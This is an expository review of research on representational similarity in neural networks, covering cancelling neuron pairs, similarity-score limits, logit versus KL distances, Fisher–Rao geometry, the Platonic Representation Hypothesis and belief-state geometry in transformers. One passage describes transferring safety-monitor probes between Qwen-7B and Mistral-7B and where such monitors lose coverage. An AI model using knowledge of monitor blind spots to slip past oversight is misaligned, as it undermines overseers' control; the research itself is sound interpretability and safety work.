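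Braun and colleagues also let networks drift at random among solutions of the same kind and measured how well one network's activations predicted another's. On average, the predictions were slightly better when the two networks computed the same function, but how tightly the kind of solution constrained the activations had a larger effect. Activations that carried irrelevant input directions predicted others well, whatever the function, because they contained more information.

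### Three operations on neurons

Theiss and colleagues, whose team includes all three authors of the linear study, extended the analysis to networks with one nonlinear hidden layer:

$$f(x) = \sum_j a_j\, \sigma(w_j \cdot x + b_j)$$

Here $w_j$ and $b_j$ are neuron $j$'s incoming weights and bias, $a_j$ contains its readout weights, and $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function. They worked out how each known function-preserving change, such as rescaling a neuron or adding neurons that cancel, affects the lists $v_j$, which they call features. Each of these changes amounts to adding features, duplicating them, multiplying them by nonzero numbers, or undoing one of these operations.

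The similarity matrix therefore splits into two parts:

$$H^\top H = \underbrace{\sum_\ell \gamma_\ell\, f_\ell f_\ell^\top}_{\text{essential}} + \underbrace{\sum_k \gamma'_k\, u_k u_k^\top}_{\text{auxiliary}}$$

In a ReLU network, each neuron switches on at the boundary where $w_j \cdot x + b_j = 0$. The function bends there unless the contributions of the neurons that share the boundary cancel. These changes must leave at least one neuron at each boundary where the function bends, although that neuron may switch on in the opposite direction. The features of these neurons form the essential part, and the features of all other neurons are auxiliary. The constraint is tighter with tanh, because every feature of the smallest equivalent network must reappear in the larger ones, although it may be scaled or duplicated.

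The numbers $\gamma_\ell$ and $\gamma'_k$ are the weights of the features in the similarity matrix. In a ReLU network they can take any positive values without affecting the function, because one can scale up a neuron's activations and scale down its readout weights to match. The weights of the essential features therefore can't reach zero, but they can become too small to influence a correlation.

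### A cancelling pair that takes over the geometry

To see how this happens, add two identical neurons to the network for $|x|$. Both compute $c\,\text{ReLU}(2 - x)$, with a readout weight of 1 for one and −1 for the other. Their contributions cancel for every $x$, so the network still computes $|x|$. On the inputs −1, 1 and 2, each neuron's activations are $3c$, $c$ and 0, so the similarity matrix gains the term

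$$2c^2 \begin{pmatrix} 9 & 3 & 0 \\ 3 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The activations for −1 and 1 were originally perpendicular. With $c = 1$ their cosine is about 0.80, and with $c = 10$ it is 0.997.

We can compare this network, which computes $|x|$, with a single-neuron network that computes $\text{ReLU}(2 - x)$, which falls steadily to zero at $x = 2$. Before the addition, the correlation between the two similarity matrices is −0.5. It rises to about 0.94 with $c = 1$ and to more than 0.999 with $c = 10$. By this measure the networks are almost identical, although they compute different functions.

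When two hidden neurons make contributions to the output that cancel, recording the hidden activations does not reveal the cancellation. Removing neurons one at a time is also misleading, because removing either one changes the output a great deal. One has to remove both together, or look at the readout weights, to learn that the function does not need them.

### Six ways to solve XOR

Cancelling pairs are artificial, but networks that happen to solve a task in different ways can also have unrelated geometry. Theiss and colleagues trained 1,000 networks, each with two ReLU neurons, on the XOR task, where the network receives one of four inputs, $(\pm 1, \pm 1)$, and has to output whether the two signs differ. Training succeeded for 296 networks, which fell into six types.

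The output depends only on the difference $x_2 - x_1$ in three of the types and only on the sum $x_1 + x_2$ in the other three. One solution from the first family computes $|x_2 - x_1|/\sqrt{2} - 1/\sqrt{2}$, where a positive output means that the inputs have different signs. Its counterpart in the second family computes $1/\sqrt{2} - |x_1 + x_2|/\sqrt{2}$. The two families compute different functions that agree on all four training points. At $(0,0)$, which was not a training point, the first solution gives −0.71 and the second gives 0.71.

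Theiss and colleagues list idealized weights for each type, from which one can calculate the correlations. Two types in each family have neurons that switch on in the same direction. Between any of these in one family and any in the other, the correlation is about −0.03. (In the remaining type of each family, every off-diagonal entry is zero, so the correlation is undefined.)

Adding a cancelling pair that copies a suitable neuron from the second family to one of these networks from the first changes its similarity matrix. The matrix's correlation with that of the second family's network rises from −0.03 to 0.89, and tripling the pair's activations raises it to 0.998. The enlarged network still computes exactly the same function, but its similarity matrix now has a correlation of 0.02 with the original. Theiss and colleagues demonstrate the same effect by adding one neuron with a readout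 weight of zero, then duplicating and rescaling it.

### How far similarity scores can move

Wider networks have more room for such changes. Theiss and colleagues consider all the ReLU networks that their function-preserving changes can produce from a given network. They ask how strongly the similarity matrices of these networks can correlate with a fixed reference matrix, which could come from another network or from brain recordings. The range of possible correlations grows with every added neuron until it reaches a limit. This limit depends on the activation function, the test inputs and the reference matrix, but not on the function the network computes.

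If the test inputs are affinely independent, the correlation with any reference can come arbitrarily close to both +1 and −1. Affine independence means that no input is a linear combination of the others with coefficients that add up to one. $P$ inputs can be affinely independent only if each has at least $P - 1$ coordinates, and randomly drawn inputs with that many coordinates almost always are. For example, 100 images with 784 pixels each would normally qualify. Adding $P(P-1)/2 - 1$ neurons to the smallest equivalent network is enough to reach the full range. For 100 inputs, that is 4,949 extra neurons.

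If the inputs are not affinely independent, some reference matrices may be impossible to match. For example, with inputs −1, 0 and 1, no ReLU network has a positive correlation with a reference in which the two outer inputs are similar to each other but not to the middle one. This is because a neuron active on both outer inputs must also be active on the middle one, where its activation is the average of the other two. The restriction comes from the choice of inputs and applies equally to every function.

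The similarity score can always approach +1, whatever the inputs, if the reference comes from another network with the same activation function. One can copy that network's neurons, arrange for their outputs to cancel, and enlarge their activations. A high score is therefore compatible with any function that such a network can compute. These theorems don't establish how often trained networks contain large auxiliary features, which is an empirical question.

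### Choosing the smallest weights

An observer who knew something about how the weights were chosen might be able to rule out most of these networks. Suppose that a ReLU neuron's incoming weights, including the bias, form a vector of length $p$ and its readout weights form a vector of length $r$. Rescaling the neuron changes $p$ and $r$ but not their product, so the sum of squares $p^2 + r^2$ is smallest when $p = r$, and then $p^2 = pr$. The neuron's weight in the similarity matrix is proportional to $p^2$, and the size of its contribution to the function is proportional to $pr$. The two therefore match in the network with the smallest sum of squared weights. That network also has no cancelling pairs, because they would add to the sum without changing the function.

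Theiss and colleagues prove a formula for the similarity matrix of every network with the smallest total. It applies if the function can be built at the given width without auxiliary neurons and with readout weights that point in the same direction for all neurons at the same boundary. It does not apply to $\text{ReLU}(x) - 0.1\,\text{ReLU}(-x)$, for example, because the two neurons share a boundary but need readout weights of opposite signs. When the condition holds, the matrix has the form

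$$\sum_q \|\beta_q\| \left( t_q\, f_q^+ f_q^{+\top} + (1 - t_q)\, f_q^- f_q^{-\top} \right).$$

The sum runs over the boundaries where the function bends. The vector $\beta_q$ is the total contribution of all the neurons at boundary $q$, and $f_q^+$ and $f_q^-$ are the features of neurons that switch on in one direction and the other there, with incoming weights of length one. The number $t_q$, between 0 and 1, is the share of the contribution that comes from neurons that switch on in the first direction. A boundary with twice the contribution counts twice as much in the geometry. For $|x|$, the only boundary is at zero, the two directions share the contribution equally, and the formula gives the first similarity matrix in this section. That remains the only geometry with the smallest weights, however many neurons we add.

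The shares $t_q$ are not always unique. For example, a tent-shaped function rises from 0 at $x = -1$ to 1 at $x = 0$ and falls back to 0 at $x = 1$. Three neurons that switch on to the right of their boundaries can compute it, and so can three that switch on to the left. Both networks have the same minimal total, but their similarity matrices are mirror images. A network with six or more neurons can mix the two solutions in any proportion, which gives infinitely many geometries. Such cases cannot occur when the contributions at different boundaries are linearly independent, as they are in all six XOR solutions.

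The answer also depends on what one minimizes. Another natural choice is the sum of the squared activations and the squared readout weights. Braun and colleagues proved that in linear networks each rule determines a single similarity matrix, but the two matrices generally differ. In their hierarchy task, minimizing activations gave a matrix that reflected the hierarchy, while minimizing weights gave one that mixed the hierarchy with similarities between the input vectors. For ReLU networks, the activation rule may have no solution. If a neuron outputs zero on every test input but affects the function on other inputs, one can keep enlarging its incoming weights and shrinking its readout weights, and the total keeps falling without reaching a minimum.

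### Whether training chooses small weights

Braun and colleagues looked for reasons why a network might end up with one of these special geometries. They found that resistance to noise in the weights requires one, but good performance on new data and resistance to noise in the inputs do not. If small, suitably scaled random errors disturb both weight matrices of a linear network, the expected loss grows with the sum of the squared activations and squared readout weights. The most robust solutions are exactly those that minimize this sum.

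A similar pattern appeared in ReLU networks with 1,024 hidden neurons that classify handwritten digits. Adding unused neurons or rescaling existing ones left the function unchanged but made the networks more sensitive to weight noise. Duplicated neurons did less damage because the noise in the copies partly averaged out.

Still, neither study proves that ordinary training reaches the minimum. Braun and colleagues deliberately left the learning algorithm out of their analysis, and they note that their results are compatible with the view that gradient descent tends toward certain solutions even without an explicit penalty. Weight decay, a common addition to training, penalizes large weights but does not guarantee the smallest possible ones.

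Gradient descent alone does not always find the smallest weights that compute a function. In the two-weight network $f(x) = abx$, the smallest weights that compute $6x$ have equal magnitudes. Training with very small steps preserves $a^2 - b^2$, so without a penalty on weight size, it reaches those weights only if $a$ and $b$ start with equal magnitudes. It gets close if the weights start very small, as they did in the digit classifiers.

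The theorems of Theiss and colleagues also cover only networks with one hidden layer and no attention or residual stream. In a transformer, the outputs of a cancelling pair sum to zero before they reach the residual stream, so the pair changes the geometry of the neuron activations but not that of the stream. The construction therefore doesn't undermine measurements taken in the stream. To change the stream in the same way, one block would have to write a feature into it and a later block would have to remove that feature. However, Theiss and colleagues don't claim that their catalogue contains every function-preserving change, so the range of geometries for a given function could be larger than they calculate.

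### Equally useful features, unequally represented

A trained network's activations can mislead an observer even if nobody has altered its weights. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses experiments in which a small feed-forward network learned to report two independent properties of a list of binary inputs, one a simple linear function of the inputs and the other a highly nonlinear one. The network learned both perfectly, including on inputs it had not seen. In the last hidden layer, however, the linear property explained more than 50% of the variance in the activations, and the nonlinear one only about 5%.

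Many standard methods treat variance as a sign of importance. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, separated the activations clearly by the easy property but barely by the hard one. Similarity matrices were misleading too. A network trained on both properties closely resembled networks trained only on the easy one and looked very different from those trained only on the hard one. In another comparison, networks that had all learned the same hard tasks resembled one another less than they resembled networks trained on easy tasks.

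Lampinen and colleagues attribute the imbalance mainly to two causes. First, networks tend to learn simple properties earlier, and what they learn first takes up more of the variance. The gap narrowed when networks trained on the hard property first. Second, networks can compute nonlinear properties in several ways that no linear map converts into one another, as the XOR families illustrate. A large network may use several of these ways at once, which spreads the hard property thinly over many directions. The imbalance generally persisted with different optimizers and with weight decay, and similar imbalances appeared in transformers.

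This is compatible with the result that the smallest weights represent each feature according to how much it matters for the outputs, because a feature in that theorem is the response of a single neuron in a network with one hidden layer. The properties in these experiments are facts about the input, which a network may compute with many neurons over several layers. Even a network with the smallest possible weights could therefore represent one such property with much more variance than another that matters equally for its outputs.

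One objection is that "bias" is the wrong word. The easy and hard properties require different computations, so perhaps the activations ought to differ, and the differences have real effects, for example on how much the activations must change to alter the output. Lampinen and colleagues are sympathetic to this objection, but their main claim is that the observer's conclusions are biased, whether or not we call the activations biased. They also accept that the easy property influences the output, so an analysis that finds only that property is correct but incomplete.

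It is less clear how to find the rest. Only two dimensions of the last hidden layer can affect this network's two outputs, and most of the others are noise, so ignoring variance altogether would not help. Interventions can confirm that a candidate direction matters, but researchers usually pick the candidates with the same variance-based methods. The researchers in these experiments also knew both properties in advance, whereas nobody has a complete list of what to look for in a language model.

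### Two networks that draw the same picture

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour, so a hidden neuron's activations across all the pixels also form a picture. Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolved pictures by repeatedly choosing which ones to breed from. The others learned by gradient descent to reproduce the finished pictures.

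The evolved and trained networks drew essentially the same skull, but their hidden neurons looked very different. Changing one weight in the evolved network could open and close the skull's mouth, while such changes in the trained network tended to distort the picture without any recognizable meaning. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's internals a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because separate parts of the network compute pieces of what could be one shared component, and entangled because changing one aspect of the picture disturbs others. They suggest that large models may have the same problem, which may limit how well those models generalize and learn.

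A few small networks that each draw one picture are weak evidence for a claim about large models, which learn from vast and varied data. The comparison also changes more than the training algorithm. The evolved networks passed through a long series of pictures that people found interesting, whereas the trained ones were given a single target from the start, so the difference may come from the sequence of goals. The effect of changing one weight also depends partly on how the network is parameterized. If we split a neuron into two copies that share its output, the network draws exactly the same picture, but changing an incoming weight of one copy has only part of the original effect.

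## Nearly equal predictions and separately trained models

If two models have exactly the same outputs, a single linear map connects their final activations. This theorem doesn't directly apply to separately trained models, because their outputs never match exactly, even when they learn from the same data. If their outputs are nearly equal, the map between their activations may be nearly linear, depending on how one measures "nearly equal".

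### Close predictions with different final activations

The usual measure of the difference between two sets of predictions is the KL divergence. For one text, it is

$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, p') = \sum_t p_t \ln \frac{p_t}{p'_t},$$

where $p_t$ and $p'_t$ are the two models' probabilities for token $t$. Each token counts in proportion to the first model's probability for it, so even a large proportional disagreement about a rare token adds very little. Ordinary training minimizes the same quantity, with the source of the training text in place of the first model.

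Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, proved that the KL divergence between two models, averaged over inputs, can be arbitrarily small even when no linear map comes close to matching their final activations. A small version of their construction uses an image classifier of width 2 with four labels. The label vectors have length $\rho$ and point at 0 degrees for "cat", 90 for "dog", 180 for "ship" and 270 for "truck". Each image's activation has length one and points along the vector of its correct label. The second model is the same, except that the label vectors and activations for "dog" and "ship" are swapped.

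The activations for cats and trucks are the same in both models and span the plane, so the only linear map that could connect the models is the identity, which gets dogs and ships wrong. For a picture of a cat, the logits for cat, dog, ship and truck are $(\rho, 0, -\rho, 0)$ in the first model and $(\rho, -\rho, 0, 0)$ in the second. Both models give "cat" the highest probability, but they rank dog and ship in opposite orders. With $\rho = 3$ the KL divergence is about 0.13. With $\rho = 10$ it is about 0.0005, because both models give nearly all the probability to "cat". The activations do not depend on $\rho$, so the mismatch between them stays the same.

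In a simulation of this kind, Nielsen and colleagues raised $\rho$ from 3 to 18, and the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when a linear map connects two sets of activations perfectly and 0 when they have no linear relation, never exceeded 0.001. Two classifiers can therefore both get arbitrarily close to a perfect training loss, on data with one correct label per input, and still have unrelated final activations.

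They also found label swaps in trained networks. In one classifier of small photographs, the activations for trucks lay between those for automobiles and ships. In a second training run, they lay between those for automobiles and horses. The two networks had nearly the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18) and a mean canonical correlation of 0.55. However, the KL divergence between them was about 1.1, so their predictions were not nearly equal even though they performed equally well. Both networks had a width of only 2, which forces the labels into a ring where each has two neighbours. The condition that makes the construction work does carry over to language models, since for most texts only a few next tokens have a probability that matters.

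### Distances that do constrain the activations

A guarantee requires a distance that gives rare tokens more weight. The 2025 paper defines one from log-probabilities. Roughly, it scales each model's log-probabilities to a common spread, takes the difference between the models, and finds how much this difference varies across texts and across tokens in the worst case. If the distance is at most $\varepsilon$, a measure of dissimilarity between the final activations, which runs from 0 to 1, is at most $2d\varepsilon$, where $d$ is the width. For a model of width 2,880, the bound is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is below 1/5,760. The photograph classifiers were too far apart for the bound to apply, and Nielsen and colleagues acknowledge that it is loose.

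A simpler distance appears in the follow-up by Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*. They first shift each model's logits so that they average zero for every text. The squared logit distance is then the average squared length of the difference between the two logit vectors:

$$d_{\text{logit}}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\|z(c) - z'(c)\|^2$$

They prove that the mean canonical correlation between the final activations is at least

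$$1 - \frac{d_{\text{logit}}^2}{d\,\mu},$$

where $\mu$ is the variance of the first model's logits along the weakest of the $d$ directions in which they vary. Close logits therefore do imply nearly linear maps, provided that the model makes real use of all its directions. Lee and Kondor have a similar theorem, in which the error depends on how evenly the unembedding matrix treats different directions.

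In the four-label example, the logit distance is $\rho\sqrt{2}$. It rises from 4.2 to 14.1 as $\rho$ goes from 3 to 10, while the KL divergence falls almost to zero. The two measures are connected, but only weakly. If both models give every token a probability of at least $\tau$, with $\tau$ below 1/3, then

$$d_{\text{logit}}^2 \le \frac{4(\ln \tau)^2}{\tau}\,\text{KL}.$$

With $\rho = 10$, the true squared distance is 200, but the upper bound from this inequality is about 350 million. A language model with 201,088 tokens must have a $\tau$ below 1/201,088, and in practice it is far below. A better proof wouldn't tighten the bound much, because the dependence on $\tau$ is the best possible apart from logarithmic factors.

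The difference has practical effects in distillation, where developers train a "student" model to copy the outputs of a "teacher". The standard method minimizes the KL divergence. In the follow-up paper's experiments, students trained this way on a synthetic task matched the teacher's accuracy of 99.9%, but their mean canonical correlation with it was only 0.58. Students trained to match the logits had the same accuracy and a correlation of 0.999. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, the KL-trained students had an accuracy of 48% and a correlation of about 0.52, while the logit-trained students had 49% and about 0.77. A third dataset contained pictures of birds with labelled attributes such as crest colour. A linear probe could read these attributes from the teacher's activations, but did little better than guessing on those of the KL-trained students. On the best of the logit-trained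 students, it came within 17 percentage points of its result on the teacher.

These were image classifiers with at most 100 classes and final layers at most 50 wide, so the size of the effect in language models is unknown. Even so, the results undermine the argument that a probe that works on a teacher model should also work on a distilled student with the same predictions. An observer with full log-probabilities can calculate the logit distance between two models, but one who only samples text can't do so in practice, because the distance depends on tokens that almost never appear in the samples.

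All these guarantees concern the final activations. Nielsen and colleagues note that extending them to earlier layers would first require identifiability results for those layers, which is an open problem.

### Geometry measured by changes in the output

Another approach is to stop comparing activations by their own angles and distances, and to measure everything by its effect on the output probabilities. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, a single-author preprint from September, proposes the Fisher–Rao distance for this purpose. For two texts $i$ and $j$ with next-token probabilities $p_i$ and $p_j$, it is

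$$d_{ij} = 2 \arccos \sum_t \sqrt{p_i(t)\,p_j(t)}.$$

The sum measures how much the two distributions overlap. It equals 1 if they are the same and 0 if no token can follow both texts, so the distance ranges from 0 to $\pi$. For probabilities of (0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.1), the overlap is about 0.89 and the distance about 0.93. By Chentsov's theorem, this is the only geometry, up to a choice of scale, that stays the same under every transformation that preserves the statistical information in the distributions.

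The same idea gives a length to a small change in an activation. Let $h$ be an activation at some layer and $\delta$ a small change to it. Then

$$\text{KL}(p_h \,\|\, p_{h+\delta}) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top G\,\delta, \qquad G = J^\top H J.$$

The matrix $J$ describes how a small change at that layer alters the final activation, and $H$ is the covariance of the token vectors under the model's token probabilities. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, each with probability 0.5, and their vectors are $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$. At the final layer, $J$ is the identity and $H$ has a 1 in its upper-left corner and zeros elsewhere. Moving the activation by 0.1 along the first coordinate changes the output by about 0.005, while moving it along the second has no effect. Rewriting the activations in other coordinates changes $G$ to match, so the predicted output change stays the same.

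Picozzi tested the formula with 99 measurements on 11 models. The ratio of the measured to the predicted change had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224. In another test, he switched off features that a sparse autoencoder had found in Pythia-410M, a small public language model. (A sparse autoencoder is a tool that rewrites activations as sums of a few learned directions.) The formula's prediction had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the actual change in the output. The strength of the feature's activation also predicted the change, but less accurately, with a rank correlation of 0.896.

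He then compared ten models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. Some were transformers, and others had recurrent or state-space designs, which carry information along a text in a running state. For each model, he calculated the Fisher–Rao distances between its predictions for 200 passages of natural text. He then checked whether these distances ranked the pairs of passages in the same order across models. The average rank correlation between models was 0.88. When he used cosine distances between activations instead, it was 0.62 for a middle layer and 0.61 for the last.

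### How much follows from predicting the same text

The correlation of 0.88 is computed only from the models' output probabilities, so it doesn't show how the models work internally. Two models with identical outputs would have a correlation of 1 however different their internals were. The matrix $G$ does depend on the internals, through $J$, but this comparison doesn't use it.

Picozzi says that convergence in this geometry follows from predictive fit. If two models' predictions for each text are close, the distances between texts can't differ much from one model to the other. For pairs of models with the same tokenizer, he calculated that their closeness on individual texts guaranteed correlations of 0.61 to 0.67. The measured correlations were 0.76 to 0.83. The models in these pairs differed quite a lot on individual texts, but the differences had little to do with which texts were near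 each other.

He also trained three kinds of network on pairs of small artificial languages with known probabilities. Changing the language changed the output geometry by almost exactly the difference between the languages, while changing the architecture made almost no difference. We would expect this if the geometry is a property of the language and any sufficiently accurate model learns it. On natural text, at least 98% of the agreement remained after he controlled for spelling, or for a predictor based on short word sequences, so the agreement isn't limited to superficial statistics. But models can share a sophisticated function and still compute it differently, so these controls don't show that the models use the same process.

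The gap between 0.88 and 0.62 may partly reflect the choice of coordinates. Ordinary training directly rewards accurate output probabilities and doesn't reward particular angles between activations, and linear maps can change cosines without changing the outputs. Picozzi found that random changes of coordinates lowered the agreement between activations further while the output geometry stayed fixed. If anything, the 0.62 needs explaining, because models with equal behaviour could have a much lower number.

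### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis to explain such agreement. It holds that as neural networks grow, their representations become more alike, even between networks trained on images and networks trained on text, and that they are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Huh and colleagues tested this by giving images to a vision model and their paired texts to a language model, then checking whether images that the vision model represents as similar have texts that the language model represents as similar. The match was closer for more capable language models.

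Later studies found similar trends with video models and in comparisons with the brain's visual system. Picozzi compared language models' activations for the names of things with the activations for pictures of them in a vision model trained without any language. The rank correlation was 0.39, and 84% of it remained after he controlled for how often the names occur together in text.

The main dispute is about the similarity scores. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that two features of larger models raise widely used scores even when there is no similarity to measure.

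Wide activations can raise similarity scores even when the activations are unrelated. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a popular score between 0 and 1, compares two whole tables of similarities between inputs, one from each model. When the activations have far more dimensions than there are inputs, unrelated random vectors are almost perpendicular. Both tables then have large entries on the diagonal and small ones everywhere else, so they match. For random activations of width $d$ on $n$ inputs, with equal variance in all directions, CKA is roughly $d/(n+d)$. This is about 0.17 when $d$ is a fifth of $n$ and about 0.89 when $d$ is eight times $n$, which is close to the range Gröger and colleagues encountered when they repeated the original comparison. The effect is smaller for real activations, which vary much more in some directions than in others.

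The other is depth. Researchers usually don't know which layers of two models correspond, so they compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models give 144 chances of a high score by luck, and two 40-layer models give 1,600.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffle the inputs of one model, so that each image is paired with the wrong text, and rerun the whole analysis each time, including the search for the best layers. They set a real score to zero unless it exceeds the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores, and they rescale the excess so that a perfect match still scores 1. This method works for any score, whereas earlier corrections by Murphy and colleagues in 2024 and Chun and colleagues in 2025 worked only for CKA. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) has since applied it both to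 scores that depend on distances and to scores that depend only on relations between inputs.

Gröger and colleagues tested 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 image–text pairs. The correction reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, and other scores that compare the whole geometry behaved similarly. The correlation stayed near 0.85 for a more local score, which counts how many of each input's ten nearest neighbours the two models share. About 1% would be shared by chance, whatever the models' width. However, the models did not agree on how far away the neighbours are. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker hypothesis, which they call Aristotelian, that models come to agree on which inputs are near each other as they improve.

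A correlation of 0.45 is still positive, and the paper reports finding little evidence for global convergence, not disproving it. Its method also assumes that the inputs are interchangeable, an assumption that fails if many of them come from the same source.

I think the neighbour result is harder to explain away than the CKA result, but it establishes less than the name "Platonic" suggests. Nearest neighbours are not a property of the function by the standard of Yao and colleagues, because stretching the activations in one direction can change the neighbours while the outputs stay the same. The agreement is therefore informative about training, which apparently doesn't scramble the neighbours even though the outputs would allow it. It is much less informative about process, because two networks can both put pictures of dogs near one another after quite different computations. The shuffling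 test rules out coincidence, but networks can pass it just by grouping the inputs in the same way.

### Moving probes between models

If models share some structure, a probe trained on one should be usable on another. Earlier studies moved probes and steering vectors between models of different sizes in the same family by fitting an affine map from one residual stream to the other. Lee and Kondor argue against trying to match the whole activation between models from different families, because much of it may have no counterpart in the other model. They match only what a chosen set of probes can detect.

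Suppose activations have three coordinates and the available probes read only the first two. Two activations that differ only in the third coordinate get the same score from every probe. Treating such activations as the same point leaves a two-dimensional space, which Lee and Kondor call the probe-visible quotient. They prove that if the probes on two models can produce the same scores for every input, the two quotients are copies of the same space, even if one model has width 3 and the other width 3,000. A detector that operates in this space can therefore transfer from one model to the other. An approximate version of the theorem covers models that agree only roughly.

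Lee and Kondor report that they used this method to transfer safety monitors, which are probes meant to flag problems, between two companies' models, from Qwen-7B to Mistral-7B, without labelled examples for Mistral. The transfer didn't cover everything, but they count it as an advantage that their method makes failures of coverage visible. Coverage fails when a monitor depends on information that the quotient discards, such as the third coordinate in the example. Aligning the other two coordinates can't recover it. Adding probes to the set enlarges the space only if both models carry the information in a form that the probes can read.

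Picozzi transferred a probe between models without using activations. He described each prompt by its Fisher–Rao distances to a fixed set of other prompts and trained a classifier to identify which of eight topics it was about. The classifier was right 72% of the time on the model it was trained on and 66% of the time on other models, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The classifier's input comes entirely from output probabilities, so its success can't be evidence about internal steps. Lee and Kondor's transfer is evidence that two models hold some of the same information in linearly readable form, but a probe doesn't establish whether either model uses that information when it produces an answer.

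### Do harder tasks leave fewer solutions?

According to a general argument, capable models must converge because harder tasks can be solved in fewer ways. A network that only has to tell cats from ships could rely on colour, texture or outline, but no single cue is enough to recognize thousands of kinds of objects. On this argument, models that can do nearly everything people do with language should have very few solutions left, and so should resemble one another.

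Theiss and colleagues reply that this holds only if the network's size stays the same. In practice, developers build larger models for harder tasks, and every neuron beyond the minimum adds freedom. Suppose an easy task needs 10 neurons and a hard one needs 1,000, and a ReLU network with twice the minimum is trained for each. The first network has 10 spare neurons and the second has 1,000. For 15 affinely independent test inputs, 104 spare neurons are enough to reach the full range of similarity scores described in the previous section, so the theorem guarantees that range for the second network but not for the first.

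The two sides are partly addressing different questions. The argument from difficulty is convincing when applied to functions. The two families of XOR networks in the previous section agree on all four training points and disagree at $(0,0)$, so a fifth training example there would eliminate one family. More data and more tasks eliminate functions in the same way on a vast scale, which should push capable models towards similar outputs. Theiss and colleagues are discussing the many networks that compute the same function. More training examples can't reduce the number of these networks, because they all give the same answers. Task difficulty can therefore explain why output geometries agree, but it can't by itself explain why activations do.

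Their reply is also limited, because it concerns which one-hidden-layer networks exist, and training may reach only a few of them. Nielsen and colleagues trained up to twenty networks of each width, with hidden layers of 16 to 256 neurons, on simple classification tasks. The wider networks have more ways to compute any given function, yet their predictions and final activations ended up more similar than those of the narrow ones, and they varied less from run to run. These were toy tasks with two-dimensional inputs, but the results show that we can't use the number of available solutions to infer how much trained networks will differ. An explanation of convergence therefore has to include which of those solutions training tends to find. It would also have to account for the pattern that Gröger and colleagues found but leave unexplained, in which the neighbours converge but the overall geometry,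 as far as anyone can tell, does not.

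## Models trained on tasks whose correct process is known

Nobody can list in advance the quantities a language model must compute to predict English well. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a small transformer on sequences from a simple random program they wrote themselves. They can then calculate what an ideal predictor of those sequences must track, and look for it in the transformer's activations.

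### Beliefs about a hidden state

The program that generates the training data is often a hidden Markov model. At each step it moves at random between a few hidden states and emits a token, and an observer sees only the tokens. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) used one called Mess3 in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. Mess3 has three states and the tokens A, B and C. At each step it stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits the token matching its new state (A for state 1, B for state 2, C for state 3) with probability 0.85, and each of the other tokens with probability 0.075.

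To predict the next token, an observer needs a probability for each hidden state. Researchers call this set of probabilities a belief state, a technical term that implies nothing about minds. Let the row vector $\eta$ be the current belief, and let the matrix $T^{(x)}$ contain the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state while emitting token $x$. Bayes' rule then gives the new belief

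$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one.

Suppose the observer starts with equal probabilities and sees A. Her belief becomes (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). Before the next token, the process may change state, which changes the probabilities to about (0.773, 0.114, 0.114). If the token is B, she multiplies these by the probability of B in each state, (0.075, 0.85, 0.075), and gets (0.058, 0.097, 0.009). Dividing by the total gives (0.355, 0.593, 0.052). If B had come first and A second, the first two numbers would be swapped, so her belief depends on the order of the tokens as well as their counts.

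A belief about three states can be represented as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Each token maps the triangle onto a smaller, distorted copy of itself, and the next token does the same to that copy. The beliefs that an ideal observer can reach in Mess3 therefore form a fractal.

### The fractal in the residual stream

Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer of width 64 on Mess3. They recorded its final residual-stream activations for every possible input of up to ten tokens. They then fitted a linear map from the 64 activation values to the three belief probabilities. The mapped points closely resembled the predicted fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004.

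A map with 64 inputs might fit many shapes, so the fit was checked with several controls. The fractal emerged gradually during training, and the fit improved as the model's predictions did. A map fitted to 20% of the data worked about as well on the other 80%. A map fitted to shuffled beliefs, with each activation paired with the wrong one, put all the points at the centre of the triangle.

In Mess3, however, an ideal predictor's outputs already contain the belief. The probability that the next token is A equals 0.114 plus 0.659 times the probability of state 1, and the same holds for the other tokens and their corresponding states. Anyone could therefore plot the fractal from the output probabilities alone. The regression also shows that the belief is a linear function of the activations. This isn't automatic, because the model's last step makes the logarithms of the probabilities, rather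 than the probabilities themselves, a linear function of the normalized final activation.

Another process in the same paper is a better test. It repeats a cycle of two random bits followed by their XOR (1 if they differ, otherwise 0). An observer who has just seen the first bit should give the next token even odds, whether that bit was 0 or 1. The observer's beliefs must still differ between the two cases, because the third token will equal the second if the first was 0 and be its opposite if the first was 1. The process has 36 distinct belief states.

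A linear regression could recover this geometry from all the transformer's layers together, but not from any single layer. The distances between the recovered points matched the distances between the true beliefs ($R^2 = 0.95$) much better than they matched the distances between next-token predictions ($R^2 = 0.31$). The last layer's output at each position is used only to predict the next token, so distinctions that matter later can disappear there, provided that earlier layers keep them where later positions can read them. However, a regression on several layers has several times as many inputs as a regression on one, which makes a good fit easier, and the shuffling and held-out tests used only Mess3.

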